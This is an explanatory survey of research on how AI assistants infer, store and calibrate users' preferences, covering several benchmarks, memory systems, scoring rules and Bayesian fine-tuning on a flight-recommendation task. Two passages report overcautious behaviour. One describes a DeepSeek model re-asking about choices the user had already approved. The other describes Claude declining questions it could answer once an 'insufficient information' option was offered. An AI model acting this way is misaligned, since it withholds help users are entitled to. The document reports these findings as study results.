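Newer models still misapply preferences. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested eight of them, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 1,227 pairs of situations. The user's preference and request are the same in both situations, but the preference should guide the answer in only one. When models wrote their own answers, they used the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of pairs and got both right in only 4% to 18%. They did better when choosing among four prepared replies, getting both right in 24% to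 66% of pairs.

In one pair, a user who normally accepts only hand-poured, single-origin coffee wants help choosing a coffee at a market. In the version where the user has only enough credit for coffee from an urn, Claude Opus 5 advised skipping it and going to another shop later. The benchmark counts this as a failure, although someone who drinks only hand-poured coffee might welcome the advice. Lu and colleagues also excluded answers that offered one option for each possibility, which are sometimes the most helpful kind. But after some revisions, two people checked a sample of 200 pairs and agreed 99% of the time about when the preference should apply, so debatable cases are unlikely to explain most of the failures.

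RPEval comes with a remedy called RP-Reasoner, which works back from a request to what the user wants, much like working back from a choice to a preference. It considers what the user might want and how they would probably have worded a request for it. A user who wanted rhythmic music would probably have asked for music, not for help sleeping, so the wording is evidence that the preference doesn't apply. Feng and colleagues report that the method improved the labels by about 35% and fixed nearly 80% of the bad cases they had collected from a large commercial assistant.

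### Storing the evidence along with the claim

HabitusMem, the system behind the jasmine tea test, is designed to prevent both kinds of error by storing each claim with the evidence for it, its scope (where it applies) and its status (whether it still holds). The birthday whisky might be stored as "friend likes smoky whisky", with one order as evidence, gifts for that friend as the scope and "active" as the status. If the user later asks the assistant to forget a preference, its status changes to "retracted".

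When a request arrives, a language model called the writer reads as much of the original conversation log as fits in its context window. It infers claims about the user, cites the messages that support them, and marks each claim's scope and status. It then passes only the claims relevant to the request to the assistant, a separate model that answers or acts. The writer starts again from the log whenever the history or the request changes, so a mistaken claim isn't automatically carried into later requests.

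Lu and colleagues trained the writer on four tasks: writing entries from conversations, updating them as new messages arrive, selecting entries relevant to a question, and selecting entries relevant to an action such as a purchase. They then tested it on 5,000 multiple-choice questions about what would suit a user, with Qwen or DeepSeek as the assistant.

| What the assistant received | Correct with Qwen | Correct with DeepSeek |
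|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 45% | 27% |
| Entries from the best other memory system | 49% | 44% |
| HabitusMem entries | 54% | 48% |
| The full history | 57% | 53% |

HabitusMem was the best of the memory systems, and its entries were about 60 times shorter than the full history. On a test of tasks such as ordering food and booking travel, Qwen succeeded in all four attempts at 13.1% of tasks with HabitusMem and 13.0% with the full history. DeepSeek did so at 12.8% with HabitusMem and 11.0% with the full history.

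The extra fields account for only a small part of the gain. A version trained to write plain statements without evidence, scope or status was only 1.3 and 1.9 percentage points less accurate. Accuracy fell far more when the writer worked without the request, to about 40% with Qwen and 34% with DeepSeek.

An assistant can also ignore the fields. In another set of short invented conversations, the user had withdrawn a preference. The writer recorded the withdrawal all ten times, but Qwen answered correctly only once and DeepSeek twice. When a preference applied only around other people and the user was alone, Qwen answered correctly all ten times and DeepSeek twice.

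The training data may even encourage overattribution. For each training question, the researchers added an entry with the relevant preference. Every such entry that was still active had the scope "always" and cited a statement by the user as evidence, although users in this dataset often only imply their preferences. A model trained on these examples could learn to record a hint as a statement and a single occasion as a general rule. Lu and colleagues also did not check whether the entries that another model wrote for training were factually correct.

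### Waiting for later behaviour

Sometimes an assistant can't yet tell how broadly a preference applies. *Not Yet in the Profile* (Kim, Shah and Wang, 2026) describes a fantasy fan who gives a fantasy drawing guide three stars out of five. The fan may be losing interest in fantasy, may dislike drawing guides, or may just dislike this book. If the fan then gives a fantasy novel five stars and another drawing guide three, a dislike of drawing guides becomes the most likely explanation.

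Their analysis of real Amazon book ratings examined what users did after giving a low rating in a genre they normally rate highly. Within the next ten ratings, they gave that genre at least four stars 64% of the time, compared with 78% after a high rating. So a low rating is some evidence that a user's taste has changed, but most users soon rate the genre highly again.

Kim and colleagues' profile manager, UAPM, stores information in three parts. The Profile holds claims with enough support, marked as general or as true only under certain conditions. The Buffer holds unresolved interpretations, with the evidence for and against each and what would settle it. The Rulebook holds rules for each user, such as how many similar ratings justify changing that user's Profile.

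For book ratings, the system works in rounds of five ratings. A separate model predicts them from the user's current Profile. The manager then compares the predictions with the actual ratings and decides what to add, change or delete. It can put a new interpretation straight into the Profile, or keep it in the Buffer and possibly move it to the Profile later. The predicting model receives only the Profile, so an interpretation still in the Buffer can't affect its predictions.

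During training, a teacher model was given data on what each user did later, and it guided a student model that was given only past data. The student could therefore learn which early interpretations tend to remain accurate, without needing future data when in use.

The table compares UAPM with the best other method that used a profile of the same size, and with a version of UAPM trained without the Buffer. Lower is better for errors, which are in stars, and higher is better for accuracy at predicting the tags users give films. An ambiguous event is a low rating in a favourite genre or a tag the user hasn't used before.

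| Test | Best other method | UAPM without Buffer | UAPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book ratings, average error | 0.594 | 0.590 | 0.580 |
| Book ratings after an ambiguous event | 0.741 | 0.719 | 0.687 |
| Film tags, accuracy | 50.6% | 48.6% | 53.1% |
| Film tags after an ambiguous event | 46.5% | 46.2% | 49.7% |

For books, removing the Buffer increased the error about three times as much after ambiguous events as overall, as we would expect if the Buffer prevents premature conclusions. For film tags, the Buffer helped no more after ambiguous events than at other times. The researchers trained each version only once, so chance differences in training could explain some of the smaller gaps.

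Later behaviour rarely settled the open questions outright. For books, the manager put 942 interpretations in the Buffer and moved only 21 of them to the Profile, and 78% were still in the Buffer when the data ended. But the manager cited something in the Buffer for about 15% of changes to the Profile, so it was using the Buffer as evidence. On longer histories, it would need some way to clear old guesses from the Buffer.

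Adding the Buffer without the Rulebook also made results worse, raising the error on book ratings from 0.596 to 0.604. An assistant needs some rule for when to stop waiting, or it may fail to learn things the user has made fairly clear.

### Known preferences that assistants don't use

An assistant that learns too little about a user, or fails to use what it has learned, can be just as unhelpful. In *Know It, Act on It*, Feng and colleagues tested 16 systems on 1,000 preferences of invented users. For each preference, they asked the system about it directly and also gave it a task where the preference should matter. In their example, an assistant correctly stores that a user is allergic to peanuts, then recommends pad thai with crushed peanuts.

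The best system, Claude 4.6 Sonnet reading the full history, acted on only about two thirds of the preferences it could recall. GPT-4o-mini acted on 16%, or 55% with Mem0. Preferences about health had the lowest rate on average, though they are often the most dangerous to ignore.

These results seem to contradict RPEval, where models used preferences too readily. Much of the difference probably arises because RPEval puts the preference in the prompt, whereas *Know It, Act on It* hides it among dozens of conversations. Feng and colleagues took 722 cases where GPT-4o-mini with Mem0 had recalled a preference but not acted on it, and found that stating the preference outright fixed 84% of them. The same assistant may therefore overuse whatever its memory system retrieves and neglect everything else.

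Models also have trouble with preferences that users only imply. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, tested seven models on the preferences of 100 invented users. Performance fell as users expressed themselves less directly, and fell again when models had to extend a preference to a new area. For example, someone who buys cruelty-free, eco-friendly cosmetics may also want eco-friendly cleaning products. Reminding the models to consider the user's past preferences helped.

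Both tests reward inferences that a careful observer would hesitate to make. In one conversation from *Know It, Act on It*, a user mentions sneezing and watery eyes on windy days when trees are in blossom, and the assistant should later know that the user has a pollen allergy. This reasonable guess is always right in the test because the researchers chose the allergy first and had a model write the conversation to fit. Guo and colleagues similarly treat the extended preferences as correct, although many people who buy cruelty-free cosmetics use ordinary bleach. A system that waits for more evidence could therefore score lower on both tests than one that jumps to conclusions.

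Some evidence already suggests that remedies for overuse have this drawback. When Hu and colleagues filtered and compressed the memories in OP-Bench, over-personalisation fell only partly, and useful personalisation often got worse. In the study of ignored suggestions, Chen and colleagues gave DeepSeek labels showing what the user had accepted, then added instructions on how to act on them. The instructions made it less likely to act without permission, but its score for getting both versions right fell from 41% to 37%, presumably because it had started asking about things the user had already approved.

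How sure an assistant should be before it acts on an inference also depends on how bad a mistake would be. If an allergic reaction is 100 times as bad as leaving out peanuts unnecessarily, the assistant should leave them out whenever the probability of an allergy is above about 1%. If ordering the wrong whisky is as bad as ordering the right one is good, it should order one only when the probability that the user will like it is above 50%. UAPM's Buffer would work well for the whisky, but it would withhold a suspected peanut allergy from the model that recommends dinner.

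An assistant could treat the two cases differently if its memory included a probability for each claim. HabitusMem describes the evidence only in words, and UAPM doesn't estimate how likely each interpretation is. Kim and colleagues mention another system, BeliefMem, that gives the assistant several possible beliefs, each with a probability. The assistant could then leave out the peanuts and ask about the whisky, provided the probabilities were accurate.

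## Measuring uncertainty about what a person prefers

Storing a probability with each claim about a user helps only if a model can tell what it knows from what it is guessing. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang tested this in a very simple setting, where a model reads a list of someone's preferences and answers a question that the list may or may not settle.

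### Questions that a list of preferences leaves open

Suppose someone ranks four dishes, with sushi first, then burgers, jambalaya and tiramisu. We can tell that they would rather have sushi and jambalaya than burgers and tiramisu, because they prefer sushi to burgers and jambalaya to tiramisu. But their preference between sushi with tiramisu and burgers with jambalaya is undetermined, because it depends on how much they like each dish. If they score the dishes 10, 4, 3 and 1, the sushi pair wins 11 to 7. If they score them 10, 9, 8 and 1, which fits the same ranking, the burger pair wins 17 to 11.

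The study's main measure is how often a model gives a definite answer to an undetermined question. With rankings of 50 items, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b gave one every time, and GPT-5.2 gave one 83% of the time. All four answered every matching determined question correctly, so the task wasn't too hard for them.

The models nearly always chose whichever set contained the highest-ranked item, even when that set held only one item and the other held more than 20. In 70% to 100% of answers, depending on the model, they applied this rule without labeling it an assumption. Letting them write code didn't help, because they wrote the same assumption into their programs.

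Describing a person's taste in real dishes in plain language didn't help either. GPT-5.2 recognised none of the 60 undetermined comparisons as undetermined, and gpt-oss-120b recognised about one. They did better when the question was about a dish missing from the ranking, recognising the problem 42% and 33% of the time respectively.

In another task, models read 150 statements about 100 items, each saying that the person prefers one item to another. Some questions could be answered only by following a chain of nine statements, and others could not be answered at all. The table shows how often models were right when they answered freely and when they chose from a list that included "there is not enough information to decide".

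| Model | No answer exists, free reply | No answer exists, option given | Answer exists, free reply | Answer exists, option given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 100% | 17% | 10% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 100% | 23% | 10% |

The option helped Gemini and had no drawbacks. It also stopped Claude from answering unanswerable questions, but Claude then stopped answering most of the questions it had been getting right. GPT-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on the unanswerable questions partly because they often failed to find a chain when there was one. Testing a model only on unanswerable questions would therefore reward it for not searching thoroughly.

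The scoring is also stricter than an assistant needs. When Claude answered an unanswerable question, it mostly compared the two items' positions, for instance by counting how many other items each one beat. If someone prefers one item to ten others and another item to none, they probably like the first more, so the guess is reasonable, but it is a mistake to present it as settled.

When a person compares two different pairs of dishes, one of which includes sushi, and their liking for each dish is equally likely to fall anywhere on a scale, the chance that they prefer the sushi pair is exactly one half. A test that accepts only "yes", "no" and "can't tell" doesn't distinguish a good guess from a coin toss, so it is better to ask for a probability.

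### Calibration and the Brier score

If a well-calibrated assistant gives each of 1,000 users a 0.30 probability of being vegetarian, about 300 of them will be. Checking calibration takes many users, because a single user's diet can't show that 0.30 was wrong.

The Brier score gives each prediction a penalty of

(p − y)²

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the thing is true and 0 if it isn't. The tester averages the penalties, and lower is better.

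In the lunch example, about 30% of the users who order the curry from the full menu are committed vegetarians. If an assistant gives each of these users a 0.70 probability of being a committed vegetarian, its expected Brier score is 0.30 × 0.30² + 0.70 × 0.70², or 0.37. If it gives 0.30 instead, its expected score is 0.30 × 0.70² + 0.70 × 0.30², or 0.21, which is the lowest any probability can achieve. This makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule, which *ConfidenceBench* (2026) defines as one that a forecaster can minimise, on average, only by reporting its true belief.

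Even the best possible assistant scores 0.21 here, since it can't tell from one curry order which users are vegetarians. The other 0.16 is the square of the error, 0.70 minus 0.30. Squaring removes the error's sign, so answers of 0.50 and 0.10 both score 0.25, although the first overattributes vegetarianism and the second ignores the curry order. To detect overattribution, a tester also has to compare the average stated probability with the true rate.

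An assistant can be well calibrated without learning anything from what users order. If 10% of users are vegetarians, an assistant that gives every user a 0.10 probability of being vegetarian is perfectly calibrated. The skill score in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) accounts for this by comparing a forecaster with one that always gives the base rate. It is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's Brier score to the base-rate forecaster's. Across all users of the full menu, always giving 0.10 results in a Brier score of 0.09, while a Bayesian observer who sees whether each user ordered the curry scores about 0.072. The observer's skill score is therefore about 0.20.

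*Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (Schwager, Münker and colleagues, 2026) applied these measures to real people. Its models predicted whether a reader of a Luxembourg news site would like or dislike a comment, given between 3 and 71 of that reader's earlier reactions. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy across ten groups of predictions, sorted by confidence.

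| Predictor | Correct | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the reader's earlier reactions that were likes | 59.0% | 0.248 | 0.064 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 49.1% | 0.281 | 0.165 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 53.6% | 0.294 | 0.200 |
| Ministral 3 8B, trained on other readers | 75.8% | 0.162 | 0.006 |

Without training, both models scored worse than the 0.25 they would have got by ignoring the comments and always answering 0.50. The 8B model's average confidence was 0.75 when it was right and 0.72 when it was wrong, so its confidence barely indicated whether it was right. It was more accurate than the 3B model but worse calibrated, which measuring accuracy alone would not have shown.

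The models were overconfident about what real people would do next, but the study doesn't show why. They may have inferred too much from a few likes or misunderstood the comments, three quarters of which were in Luxembourgish. Both models are small, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite got 69% right without training, but its developer's interface doesn't provide the probabilities needed to check its calibration.

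### Getting a probability out of a model

The easiest way to find out how probable a model considers something is to ask it for a number. A tester can also ask for a plain answer many times and count how often each one appears, or read the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word).

Sun and Zhang (2025), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, prove that the average token probability of an answer equals the share of runs in which the model gives it, provided the replies are drawn in proportion to those probabilities. In their study of simulated shoppers, reading the probabilities took as little as a twentieth of the computation that counting replies did. A model that writes some text before its answer can favor different answers in different runs, so the tester still needs to average the probabilities over several runs.

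Both methods measure how often a model gives an answer, which can differ from the probability it assigns to that answer being true. If a model assigns a probability of 0.30 to a user being vegetarian, its best reply to a yes-or-no question about this is "no" every time. Counting those replies would suggest a probability of 0.

Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* that a model can name the same option almost every time yet spread its stated probabilities over many options. They asked Llama 3.3 70B which of 300 airports a traveller from Indianapolis would fly to. When it had to name one, it chose Chicago O'Hare in all 300 runs at a low randomness setting and in 97% of runs at a high one. When it had to state a probability for each airport, its answers covered 34 or 35 destinations.

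The most likely destinations changed little when Huang and colleagues repeated the question to the same model, but a lot when they switched models. The 70B and 405B versions of Llama agreed on the most likely destination for only 6 of 20 traveller profiles. The researchers had no data on real travellers, so they couldn't tell which model was closer to the truth.

Counting only a few replies also means that a fairly strong preference and a near certainty often get the same probability. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) took four replies per prompt and added half a reply to each side, so four identical replies gave odds of 4.5 to 0.5, or a probability of 0.9. The method can't go above 0.9, and all four replies agreed on 73% to 79% of prompts.

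Variation between replies is a poor measure of uncertainty about a person too. *Agentic-Priors* asked a model eight times for quantities such as what a traveller would pay to save time, and used the spread of its answers to measure its uncertainty. The spread was far too small. Asking the model for a plausible range was no better. The ranges had to be about 16 times as wide before a Bayesian learner starting from them could learn from the traveller's choices as quickly as it did when starting from a fixed, broad prior. Too much confidence in a first guess causes underattribution later, because the learner hardly updates on the person's actual choices.

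Stated probabilities look more promising in strong models. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred each model's belief from many different responses and found that a single stated probability preserved more than 90% of that belief's predictive value in the best models, but much less in weak ones. Studies disagree about whether stated or token probabilities are better calibrated, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the result can depend on how researchers compare them, even when the answers are identical.

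Researchers can also check whether a stated probability could be the belief that a model acts on. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) argues that if it is, the model's actions should contain no information about the truth beyond that probability. For example, an assistant might assign a group of users the same 0.30 probability of being vegetarian but order meat for only some of them. If the rest turn out to be vegetarian more often than those it ordered meat for, the assistant was using information that it left out of the 0.30.

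### One user, two prices

A model's answers about a person may also contradict each other. Suppose a model says that a user would pay up to $300 for one hotel room and up to $380 for another, and both cost $250. The second room is the better deal by $80, so the user should be indifferent between the two if the second room's price rose by $80.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models both kinds of question, 15 times each, about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. Each prompt briefly described what the user cared about. The two methods gave significantly different results in 42% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model. In 2% to 13% of comparisons, the results clearly favoured opposite offers, so an assistant could book a different room depending on how its developer phrased the question.

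The researchers then looked for the single set of values that best fitted each model's answers. The typical remaining error was 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotels, though the hotel questions had a different structure. Even Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had errors of nearly 20% for hotels.

Ford and colleagues did not test people, whose answers about what they would pay also depend on how the question is asked. A model could also get a perfect score on the test by assigning the same values to every user. The results mainly show why a tester who finds that a model seems to infer stable values too readily should check that it still does so when the question is reworded.

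### A proposal for a direct test

Nobody appears to have published a test that varies how freely a person made a choice, shows that choice to a model, and compares the model's predicted probability with what the same person did later. The test proposed below would do this, using mostly published methods.

*Agentic-Priors* is the closest template. It showed a model a person's choices one at a time and scored the model's predictions of three other choices by the same person. But most of those choices came from surveys, and it didn't vary how constrained people were.

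In the proposed test, participants eat five lunches from a kitchen that the tester runs. Each menu has one meatless dish and either one or five others. Half of the participants choose freely. Staff ask the other half to take the meatless dish because the kitchen made too much of it, but participants can refuse. The tester assigns menus and requests at random, so vegetarians can't select their own situation. The refusals show how much pressure the request exerts.

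Each participant then chooses ten more lunches, without any request, from menus with several good dishes both with and without meat. Someone who picks a meatless dish at least eight times counts as mostly vegetarian. The model's input describes the participant's first one, two or five lunches, including the menus and any requests. Its output is an estimate of the probability that the person is mostly vegetarian.

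The tester finds the true rate by counting what share of the people who took the meatless dish from six options at their first lunch turn out to be mostly vegetarian. The model's average answer for these people should match that rate. If the rate is near 0.30, measuring it to within about five percentage points takes around 320 such people. If a third of participants pick that dish, the tester would need roughly 1,000 participants for that condition alone.

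Human observers would answer the same question and be paid according to their Brier scores. Each would see only one menu size, since people are more likely to notice a menu's size when they can compare several. A Bayesian observer would use half of the participants to learn how often people with each later pattern take the meatless dish in each situation, then judge the other half. Its performance would show how well anyone could do with the information available.

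As with an assigned essay, the tester should also check the model's answers against the model's own estimates of how many people are mostly vegetarian and how many of each kind would order the dish. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) ran a similar check on judgments about people. The likelihood ratio was infinite for 99% of GPT-4o's answers and 96% of Claude's, because the model gave one kind of person no chance of behaving as described. If a model gives meat-eaters no chance of ordering the curry, then by its own estimates a single order proves that someone is vegetarian, and the check can't detect overattribution. The tester therefore needs dishes that plenty of meat-eaters like.

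Each question should be asked in a new conversation. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when the user supplies it, so an earlier guess about a participant could inflate a model's confidence in the next one.

### Telling overattribution from general overconfidence

A model that says 0.60 when the right answer is 0.30 may be making any of several mistakes. A rule by the economist David Grether, which *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) applies to language models, helps to tell them apart. It adds two weights to Bayes' rule:

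log(posterior odds) = α × log(likelihood ratio) + β × log(prior odds)

A Bayesian observer has α = 1 and β = 1. An observer with α above 1 gives too much weight to the evidence, and one with β below 1 gives too little weight to how common vegetarians are. The table applies the rule to one curry order in the original lunch example.

| Observer | Full menu | Little else left |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistake | 0.30 | 0.105 |
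| Counts the evidence double (α = 2) | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| Gives the base rate half its weight (β = 0.5) | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Ignores the menu | 0.30 | 0.30 |

With the full menu alone, a tester could hardly distinguish the second observer from the third, and the fourth would look perfect. The constrained choice separates these observers, and it also separates overattribution from a general habit of giving extreme answers. When the right answer is about 0.1, that habit would push a model's answer towards 0, while overattribution would push it up.

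A model might also count evidence double on any subject, not just people, so the test needs a version without people. *BayesBench* (2026) provides one by adapting an old psychology task in which someone draws poker chips from a bag and judges which kind of bag it is. Suppose that 10% of bags hold 95% red chips and the rest hold 25%. Drawing one red chip then raises the probability that the bag is mostly red to 0.30, which is also the probability that a person is vegetarian after one curry order.

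If a model gives 0.62 for both the bag and the diner, it overreacts to evidence in general. If it gives 0.30 for the bag and 0.62 for a diner described with the same numbers, it overreacts only when the evidence is about a person. A third version would describe the diner without numbers, as in real life, and any further error would come from the model's assumptions about who eats what.

This comparison matters because a model may generally err in the opposite direction. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that every model it tested changed its beliefs too little, though larger models came closer to Bayes' rule. If a model were too cautious about chips but too quick to judge people, its calibration score averaged over many subjects might look about right.

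### Why later choices can't reveal motives

Ten later lunches are good evidence of what someone will order, but weaker evidence of what they prefer. Someone with a fixed routine, such as always taking the first dish on the menu, will follow it at all fifteen lunches. Changing the order of the dishes would keep that habit from looking like a preference for one dish, but other habits could still look like one. People who took the curry at the first five lunches because staff asked them to may also have come to like it, so the tester should compare their later choices with those of people who got no request.

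A preference shown at lunch may not extend beyond food either. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026) measured 547 people's attitudes to risk in several ways. Their answers to psychological surveys predicted what kind of advice they wanted from a chatbot, but their choices between lotteries did not. A model could therefore predict someone's lunches correctly and still be wrong to record that person as cautious, principled or kind to animals.

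The hardest thing to check is why people chose as they did. More lunch choices of the same kind won't show whether someone avoids meat out of concern for animals or on a doctor's advice, because both motives predict the same orders. The tester would need later choices for which the motives make different predictions, such as whether a participant picks a leather wallet or a cloth one as a thank-you gift. Someone who avoids meat for the animals' sake should tend to refuse the leather, while someone following a doctor's advice has no reason to. But people also choose wallets for their looks, so the tester would need several such choices and would still be unsure about individuals.

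Experimenters can remove that doubt by inventing a person and setting that person's preferences themselves. In *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), people predicted the behaviour of computer players whose preferences the researchers had programmed, so the researchers knew the right answers. Researchers could give a language model the same test. But a programmed player acts on its preferences according to a fixed formula, so the test wouldn't show whether the model can infer why real people eat what they eat.

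The remaining option is to ask the participants. The reasons they give may be incomplete or self-flattering, but they would show roughly how common each motive is among people who mostly avoid meat. If half of them cite concern for animals, a model given only a participant's order should assign that motive a probability of about 0.5. An answer of 0.9 would be too high on average, even though nobody can tell which participants it is wrong about.

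## Training models to update their beliefs about a user's preferences

If researchers can calculate how much a choice should change a belief about someone, they can train a model to change its beliefs by that amount. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026) tried this with simulated users in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They knew each user's preferences exactly, so they could always work out the right conclusion.

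### The flight task

In each of five rounds, a user and a model are both shown three flights, described by departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The model recommends one, and the user replies with the flight they prefer. The model is never told the preferences behind these choices.

The user is a short program with a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 for each feature. For price, −1 means a strong preference for cheap flights, 0 means price doesn't matter, and 1 means a strong preference for expensive flights. The program multiplies each weight by the flight's value on that feature, adds the results, and chooses the flight with the highest total. With five possible weights for each of four features, there are 625 combinations. Qiu and colleagues excluded the user whose weights are all 0, leaving 624.

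The study compared the models with a Bayesian assistant, which starts by treating all 624 users as equally likely. After each choice, it rules out every user who would have chosen differently. It then averages the remaining users' weights and recommends the flight that scores best on those averages.

Suppose the three flights differ only in price, and the user takes the cheapest. This rules out the 250 users who prefer expensive flights. Of the 374 who remain, 250 prefer cheap flights and 124 don't care, so the assistant's formula raises the probability that this user prefers cheap flights from 0.40 to 0.67. The correct probability is 0.86, because users who don't care pick at random and take the cheapest flight only a third of the time. The formula ignores this, but exact ties are uncommon when flights differ in several ways. If all three flights were identical, the choice would rule out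 nobody.

After each round, the researchers tested the recommendations on 100 new sets of three flights:

| | Correct after one round | Correct after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian assistant | 58% | 81% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| People, tested with 48 of the users | 39% | 47% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Random guessing | 33% | 33% |

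### What a score near chance means

Gemma scored 37% after both the first round and the last, which shows that it learned almost nothing from any of the choices. This is closer to underattribution than to inferring too much from the first choice and ignoring the rest. A model that inferred too much from the first choice would still usually lean the right way, and the Bayesian assistant reached 58% from that choice alone, so such a model should have scored well above 37%. Gemini's scores of 45% and 51% could fit either explanation. Accuracy also doesn't measure how confident a model is.

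Gemma also had trouble using information about a user's preferences. When the researchers gave it the Bayesian assistant's estimate of those preferences, it still picked the right flight only 38% of the time. In another test, they asked Gemma to rate the user's preferences and worked out the best flight from its ratings, which raised accuracy to 48%. The ratings therefore contained a little information about the users that Gemma's recommendations did not reflect.

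*Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, a Google Research article by two of the researchers (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026), reports that untrained models often fall back on simple rules, "like assuming everyone wants the cheapest option". This is a mistake about users in general, and a model can make it before seeing any choices. Before the first round, Gemini 1.5 Pro expected users to prefer cheap, short and early flights. Gemma mostly expected them to have no preference, except for fewer stops, so the cheapest-flight rule doesn't describe every model.

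The rule is also more sensible than these scores suggest. The simulated users are as likely to prefer expensive flights as cheap ones, so the test penalises knowledge of what real people usually prefer, even though that knowledge would help a real assistant. When 500 real people played the user, most preferred cheap flights, and the untrained models did well from the start, although they still didn't improve as they saw more choices.

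The models in this test are far behind those of late 2026, and newer ones may do much better without special training.

### Learning from a teacher's guesses

Qiu and colleagues then trained three small models on example conversations, ten for each user. In one version, the assistant knew the user's preferences and always recommended the right flight. In the other, the Bayesian assistant made the recommendations, and many were wrong, especially in the early rounds. The table shows accuracy after five rounds. The researchers trained the models only on flights, so the hotel and shopping results show whether the skill transfers.

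| Model and task | Untrained | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, flights | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B, flights | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, flights | 37% | 53% | 68% |
| Gemma 2 9B, hotels | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Gemma 2 9B, shopping | 54% | 61% | 73% |

The models learned more from the Bayesian assistant's guesses, even though some were wrong, than from correct answers, probably because the correct answers depend on information the model doesn't have. Suppose flight A is best for 50% of the users whose preferences fit the choices so far, flight B for 30% and flight C for 20%. Conversations with correct answers will recommend the flights in those proportions, and nothing in the conversations explains why the recommendations differ. The Bayesian assistant makes the same recommendation every time it sees the same evidence. A model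 could in principle learn from either set of conversations that A is the best guess, but the Bayesian assistant's conversations make this much clearer.

A control experiment showed that not all wrong answers help. When the researchers replaced 40% of the correct answers with random wrong ones, Gemma reached only 45% accuracy. The teacher's initial assumptions mattered less. A teacher that began with expectations opposite to Gemma's still raised Gemma's accuracy to 66%, compared with 76% for a teacher that treated all users as equally likely.

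The hotel task has the same structure as the flight task, but its features are distance, price, rating and amenities. The shopping task differs more from the flight task, because it uses descriptions of real products and its simulated users have goals such as finding a machine-washable shirt. Training on flights raised Gemma's shopping accuracy from 54% to 73%, while training on shopping raised it to 84%.

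The result most relevant to overattribution is that training made Gemma more sensitive to how much a choice reveals about a user's preferences. A choice among flights that differ only in price, for instance, is clearer evidence than one among flights that differ in every way. Untrained Gemma did no better after informative sets of options than after uninformative ones. Both kinds of training helped, and training on Bayesian guesses helped more, though even then the gains levelled off for the most informative sets. Training can therefore teach a model to consider which options the user had, at least when those options are the only limit on the user's choice.

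An assistant with a memory also has to put what it has learned into words, and training on recommendations doesn't always teach this. After training, Gemma and Llama rated the user's preferences accurately enough to pick the right flight 72% of the time. Training raised the accuracy of Qwen's recommendations from 37% to 68%, but its ratings supported the right choice only 36% of the time, about the same as before. A user profile written by Qwen could be nearly useless even though the model's recommendations were good.

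### Real people's inconsistent choices

The 500 people who played the user stated their preferences first and then chose flights. Their choices matched those preferences only 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choices. Some may have been careless, and others may have cared about things the questionnaire didn't cover.

The Bayesian assistant can't allow for either possibility. Like an observer who thinks people never make mistakes, it rules out a user's real preferences after a single inconsistent choice. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) later studied the same task in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*. They found that the assistant's accuracy in the fifth round fell from 81% to 68% when one of the user's choices was random, and to 42% when three were.

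When between 10% and 60% of a simulated user's choices were wrong, Gemma trained on the Bayesian assistant's guesses made better recommendations than the assistant itself. The trained models also outperformed the assistant with real people. Perhaps imitating it imperfectly kept them from completely ruling out any possible preferences. An assistant that expected occasional mistakes might be a better teacher, but Qiu and colleagues did not train a model on one.

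### What changed inside the model

Tsvilodub and colleagues investigated whether the trained models had learned to track beliefs about the user or only to copy recommendations. They compared the two trained versions of Gemma:

| Measure | Trained on Bayesian guesses | Trained on correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the Bayesian assistant's recommendation | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Correlation between the model's uncertainty and the assistant's | 0.61 | 0.30 |
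| Correct response when researchers changed its internal belief | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Agreement when a formula chose the flight from its internal beliefs | 0.86 | 0.78 |

The first two rows concern behaviour. Uncertainty means how evenly the model spreads its probability over the three flights. The model trained on Bayesian guesses was more often uncertain when the assistant was too. When it disagreed with the assistant, it tended to favour the assistant's second choice over its third.

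The last two rows report results from probes, simple classifiers that the researchers trained to read the Bayesian assistant's beliefs about the user from the models' internal activity. In both trained models, the probes began to work in the middle layers, roughly 15 to 25 of 42. Their readings matched the assistant's beliefs more closely in the model trained on the assistant's guesses. The probes recovered almost nothing from untrained Gemma.

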